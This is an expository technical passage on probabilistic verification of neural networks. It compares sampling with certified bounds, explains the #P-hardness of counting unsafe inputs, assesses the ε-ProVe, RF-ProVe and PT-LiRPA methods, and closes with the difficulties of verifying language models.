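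Certified bounds are therefore the better choice for small networks with few random inputs, especially when a failure is rare or might be confined to a small, unexpected region. They also suit cases where a 95 percent guarantee isn't enough for formal reasons, such as when a later proof uses the bound. In practice, a sampling bound with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong is often just as good as a certified one, since an error in the assumed input density or in the verifier's code may well be more likely.

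Sampling is better for most other purposes. It works with any network or simulator we can run, it needs only a source of random inputs, and a few tens of thousands of runs give the whole CDF to within about 0.01. Splitting and importance sampling extend it to rare failures of large models, but their estimates can miss entire regions of failures.

We can also combine the two approaches, as Wang and Tsiotras do when they estimate the probabilities of their branches by sampling. On the 8 × 8 grid for the distance network, 44 cells certainly satisfy the condition that the output is at most 1/2, and the 8 undecided cells have a total probability of 0.125. If we draw 1,000 samples from the undecided cells only, the sampling error of 0.043 is multiplied by 0.125, which reduces it to 0.0054. We would need 64,000 samples from the whole square for the same accuracy.

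The combination is even more useful for rare failures. After the 68 checks for outputs above 0.999, the verifier has proved that every failure lies in two small cells, so there is no risk of sampling from the wrong region, as there is with importance sampling. About 13 percent of the points in these cells are failures. With 1,000 samples from them, we can typically place the failure probability between 0.8 and 1.2 in a million with 95 percent confidence.

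## How large a network can be handled?

Certified bands have so far covered small networks with few random inputs. One obstacle is that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, as Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. Nobody therefore expects an exact method for computing output probabilities to be fast for every network.

### Why counting unsafe inputs is hard

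NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three terms with "or". #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many choices satisfy the formula. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and we can quickly translate every other problem in #P into it. A fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for such a problem would prove P = NP, because we can tell from the count whether there is at least one solution.

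The proof turns a formula into a ReLU network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- A clause with the terms p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false.
- The output is the sum of the clauses, so it equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true.

For example, the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)" becomes

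f(a, b, c) = 2 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

The output is 2 for six of the eight possible inputs and 1 for the other two, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). If we define an output of 2 as unsafe, counting the unsafe inputs is the same as counting the choices that satisfy the formula.

The proof assumes that every input is 0 or 1. If a, b and c are uniform between 0 and 1, the output is 2 with probability 2/3 instead of 6/8, because the inputs can be fractions. We can fix this by adding steep ReLUs that round almost every input to 0 or 1. The remaining error can be made so small that we can still recover the exact count from the output probability. Computing F(y) exactly is therefore #P-hard for uniform inputs, and Boetius and colleagues conclude that probabilistic verification in general is #P-hard.

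Approximation can be just as hard. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can get the count right even to within a constant factor, because it would have to tell zero solutions from one. Sampling can, however, quickly estimate a probability to within an absolute error of, say, 0.01 with high confidence. #P-hardness doesn't rule out a fast deterministic method for this, but nobody has found one that works for all networks.

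These results are for the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier. The counting paper also presents an exact algorithm that runs branch and bound until no part of the input space is undecided. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and reached the 24-hour limit with five inputs. The theorem doesn't explain the three hours, because a typical network of that size has only about 2,000 activation regions, few enough for exact integration.

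The same paper offers a randomised alternative, CountingProVe, which returns an interval for the violation rate with at least 99 percent confidence. For a network with a true violation rate of 55.22 percent, it took 34 minutes and returned an interval of 54.13 to 57.5 percent. Plain sampling gives an interval of the same width and confidence with about 9,300 runs of the network.

### How many activation regions are there?

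Exact integration has to visit every activation region that the input can reach. For three layers of 32 neurons and ten inputs, the worst-case growth formula that Kofnov and colleagues cite gives 32³⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. Other ways of counting give much lower numbers for the same network:

| Way of counting | Regions |
|---|---|
| Width to the power of inputs × layers | 10⁴⁵ |
| All on-off patterns of 96 neurons (2⁹⁶) | at most 8 × 10²⁸ |
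| Most regions that 32 hyperplanes can form in ten dimensions, cubed for three layers | at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Hanin and Rolnick's formula for random networks, 96¹⁰/10! | about 2 × 10¹³ |

The last row sets the constant in their formula to 1, which fits their measurements on two-dimensional slices but may not hold for ten inputs. If it does, the real count is about 10³² times smaller than in the first row, but still too large. A program that processed a million regions per second would need about seven months to list them, before integrating over any.

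If only three of the ten inputs are random and the others are fixed, the same formula gives 96³/3!, or about 150,000 regions. The number of random inputs therefore matters far more than the total number of inputs.

### Sizes reached so far

The largest published examples answer different questions, so their sizes are not directly comparable:

| Result | Random inputs | Hidden neurons | Guarantee |
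|---|---|---|---|
| Band on the whole CDF (Kofnov and colleagues) | 1, and up to 3 in other tests | 56 | Certain |
| Output ranges with probabilities, which give the whole CDF (Goubault and Putot) | 5 | 300 | Certain, apart from rounding |
| Bounds at one threshold (PV, Boetius and colleagues) | 4 | 10,000 | Certain, apart from rounding |
| Bounds at one threshold (hull method, Li and colleagues) | 9 | 100 | Certain, apart from rounding |
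| Yes or no at one threshold (BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras) | 3,072 | about 10,000 | Statistical, because of sampled probabilities |

Each answer in the last row concerns small noise around a single image, which helps explain why that row looks far ahead of the others. Small noise leaves most neurons always active or always inactive. Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden neurons whose pre-activations for the clean image are spread like a standard normal distribution. If the noise moves each pre-activation with a standard deviation of 0.01, only about 24 neurons are within three standard deviations of switching. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 630 are. A verifier that splits on neurons can handle 24 uncertain neurons, which have at most 17 million on-off patterns, but it cannot handle 630 unless the linear bounds settle the question early.

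A yes-or-no answer also allows the verifier to stop early. If the true probability is 0.999, the verifier can show that it is at least 0.95 with a lower bound that misses almost 5 percent of the total probability. A narrow band on the whole CDF doesn't allow a gap that large. None of these results bounds the output distribution of an image classifier over all the images it might receive.

### ε-ProVe: boxes that are almost entirely safe

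Some methods give up certainty to handle larger problems. ε-ProVe, from the paper on enumerating safe regions, splits the input space into boxes like a branch-and-bound verifier, but tests each box with random inputs instead of linear bounds. It labels a box safe if all n sampled inputs are safe, and unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats, down to a smallest size ε.

If the safe share of a box is less than R, the probability that all n samples from it are safe is below Rⁿ. For R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, this bound is about 2 in 100 million. Marzari and colleagues use these values to claim, with 99.9 percent confidence, that at most 0.5 percent of every accepted box is unsafe.

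The paper's confidence calculation counts only the boxes that the algorithm returns, but the algorithm could wrongly accept any box it tests. With up to 18 successive splits, it could test about 524,000 boxes, which would lower the guaranteed confidence to 98.7 percent. Using more samples per box would restore the 99.9 percent with little extra computation.

A second guarantee is that if the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are all at least kε, the method's boxes cover at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. This requires k ≥ 3 and 1 − R < ε^d. With R = 0.995 and five inputs, ε would have to exceed 0.34, and a box with sides of 3ε would no longer fit into the input space. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the paper's experiments with five or more inputs. It also doesn't apply to safe sets with slanted borders, like those of the distance network.

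In 27 seconds on one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found 2,462 boxes that covered 97.5 percent of the input region. Sampling a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimated safe share of 99.25 percent. Sampling is therefore better for estimating the probability, while ε-ProVe is useful for showing where the safe inputs are. Its largest test used a network with 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

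Both of ε-ProVe's error limits refer to volume, so if the inputs are not uniform, most of a box's probability could lie in the unsafe 0.5 percent, unless we draw the test inputs from the actual input density. ε-ProVe can also miss rare failures. For example, if we call outputs of the distance network above 0.999 unsafe, 3,500 samples would almost certainly contain no unsafe outputs, and ε-ProVe would accept the entire square as safe.

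### RF-ProVe: fewer and larger boxes

RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds its boxes with a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on random subsets of the data. The method has three steps:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and record which outputs have the desired property.
2. Train many shallow trees on these examples. Each end point of a tree is a box, and the method keeps those that contain only positive examples.
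3. Draw n = ln δ / ln R new inputs in each box, and accept the box if all of them are positive. For δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379.

A box in which less than 99.5 percent of the volume is positive passes this test with probability below 0.001. That limit holds for each box separately, and extending it to 1,024 candidate boxes at once would take about 2,760 samples per box. The method also skips the test for boxes that already contain n training examples, even though the tree used those examples to choose the boxes' borders.

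Overlaps between boxes can raise the total error. Suppose two boxes of volume 1 overlap so much that together they cover a volume of only 1.1. If 0.5 percent of each box is unsafe, and all of that unsafe volume lies outside the overlap, then about 0.9 percent of the combined region is unsafe. The paper's theorem gives 0.5 percent, which holds only without such overlaps.

RF-ProVe has a coverage guarantee similar to ε-ProVe's, but it requires a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20,000 examples and these settings, the condition can't hold for more than two inputs. The measured results were nevertheless strong. On DubinsRejoin, a flight-control task, the aim was to cover 90 percent of the inputs with the desired property:

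| Method | Boxes | Covered | Wrong points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP, with proofs | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

In synthetic tests with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe still covered more than 75 percent, with an error below 5 percent. The paper leaves out image classifiers, partly because a box of pixel values is not very informative about safety.

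### PT-LiRPA: sampled ranges inside a verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) keeps linear bound propagation but changes the pre-activation ranges it starts from. Provable ranges are often too wide, so the paper's method, PT-LiRPA, instead uses the smallest and largest values in a random sample.

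In an example network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, the true output range is −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, and CROWN with sampled ranges gives −34.4 to 24.2.

The weaker of the paper's two guarantees is that, with a chosen confidence, the linear bound holds on at least a fraction R of the input region. This adds little if we only want a probability. If about 4,600 random inputs all give positive outputs, we can already conclude with 99 percent confidence that the output is positive on at least 99.9 percent of the region (R = 0.999).

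The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. It widens each sampled range by a margin based on extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest sampled values, the lower end moves down by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where p is the accepted error probability and a describes how quickly values thin out near the minimum. With m neurons, the stated confidence is 1 − 2mp.

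The theory holds in the limit of many samples and the program has to estimate a, so this is not a proof in the usual sense. The exponent in the formula also appears to be inverted. Under the paper's assumptions, an exponent of −1/a gives the confidence 1 − p, while the printed exponent gives (1 − p)^(a²). For p = 0.01, the printed exponent gives 96 percent if a = 2 and 78 percent if a = 5. In the paper's example, one neuron's widened range ends at 6.99, although the neuron can reach 7.

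PT-LiRPA works on larger networks than the box methods. In tests on image classifiers, it certified noise levels up to 3.31 times as high as those certified by related probabilistic methods, with a stated confidence of at least 99 percent. It also gave answers for some competition problems that leading verifiers couldn't settle. These tests check whether the prediction stays the same for all inputs in a small region, so they don't provide an output distribution.

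### What stands in the way of language models

The experiments behind the certified bounds above use fully connected and convolutional networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add several difficulties.

**Discrete inputs.** For a language model, an output probability is a sum over texts instead of an integral. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier could bound many texts at once by enclosing the tokens' vectors in a box, but almost all points in the box would correspond to no token. The bounds would be loose because they would have to cover those points too.

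If only a few tokens vary, no bounds are necessary. A prompt with three gaps and 100 options for each has a million versions, and running the model on all of them gives the exact output distribution, apart from rounding.

Attention layers take a weighted average of information from different tokens, with weights that depend on the input. This involves products and a softmax, and simple bounds don't account for how these quantities depend on each other. Suppose two tokens have scores between 0 and 1 and both carry the value 1. The weights always add up to 1, so the average is exactly 1. But each weight alone can lie anywhere between 0.27 and 0.73, so interval bounds put the average between 0.54 and 1.46. Such errors can grow over dozens of layers.

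If each token becomes a vector of 4,000 numbers, a text of 1,000 tokens has four million input values. Image classifiers also have many inputs, but bounds can be computed for them when the noise is small. Adding small noise to token vectors doesn't represent a realistic change in a text.

**The input distribution.** Engineers can measure a sensor's noise, but there is no agreed distribution of prompts. Wu and Hilton had to choose artificial distributions for their small transformers. Real prompts differ between users and change over time, and some people write them to cause failures.

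Another language model could define the input distribution, since it assigns a probability to every text, but this would make verification harder. A verifier must compute the total probability of large sets of texts. For independent tokens this is a simple product, but for texts from a language model it is another sum with far too many terms.
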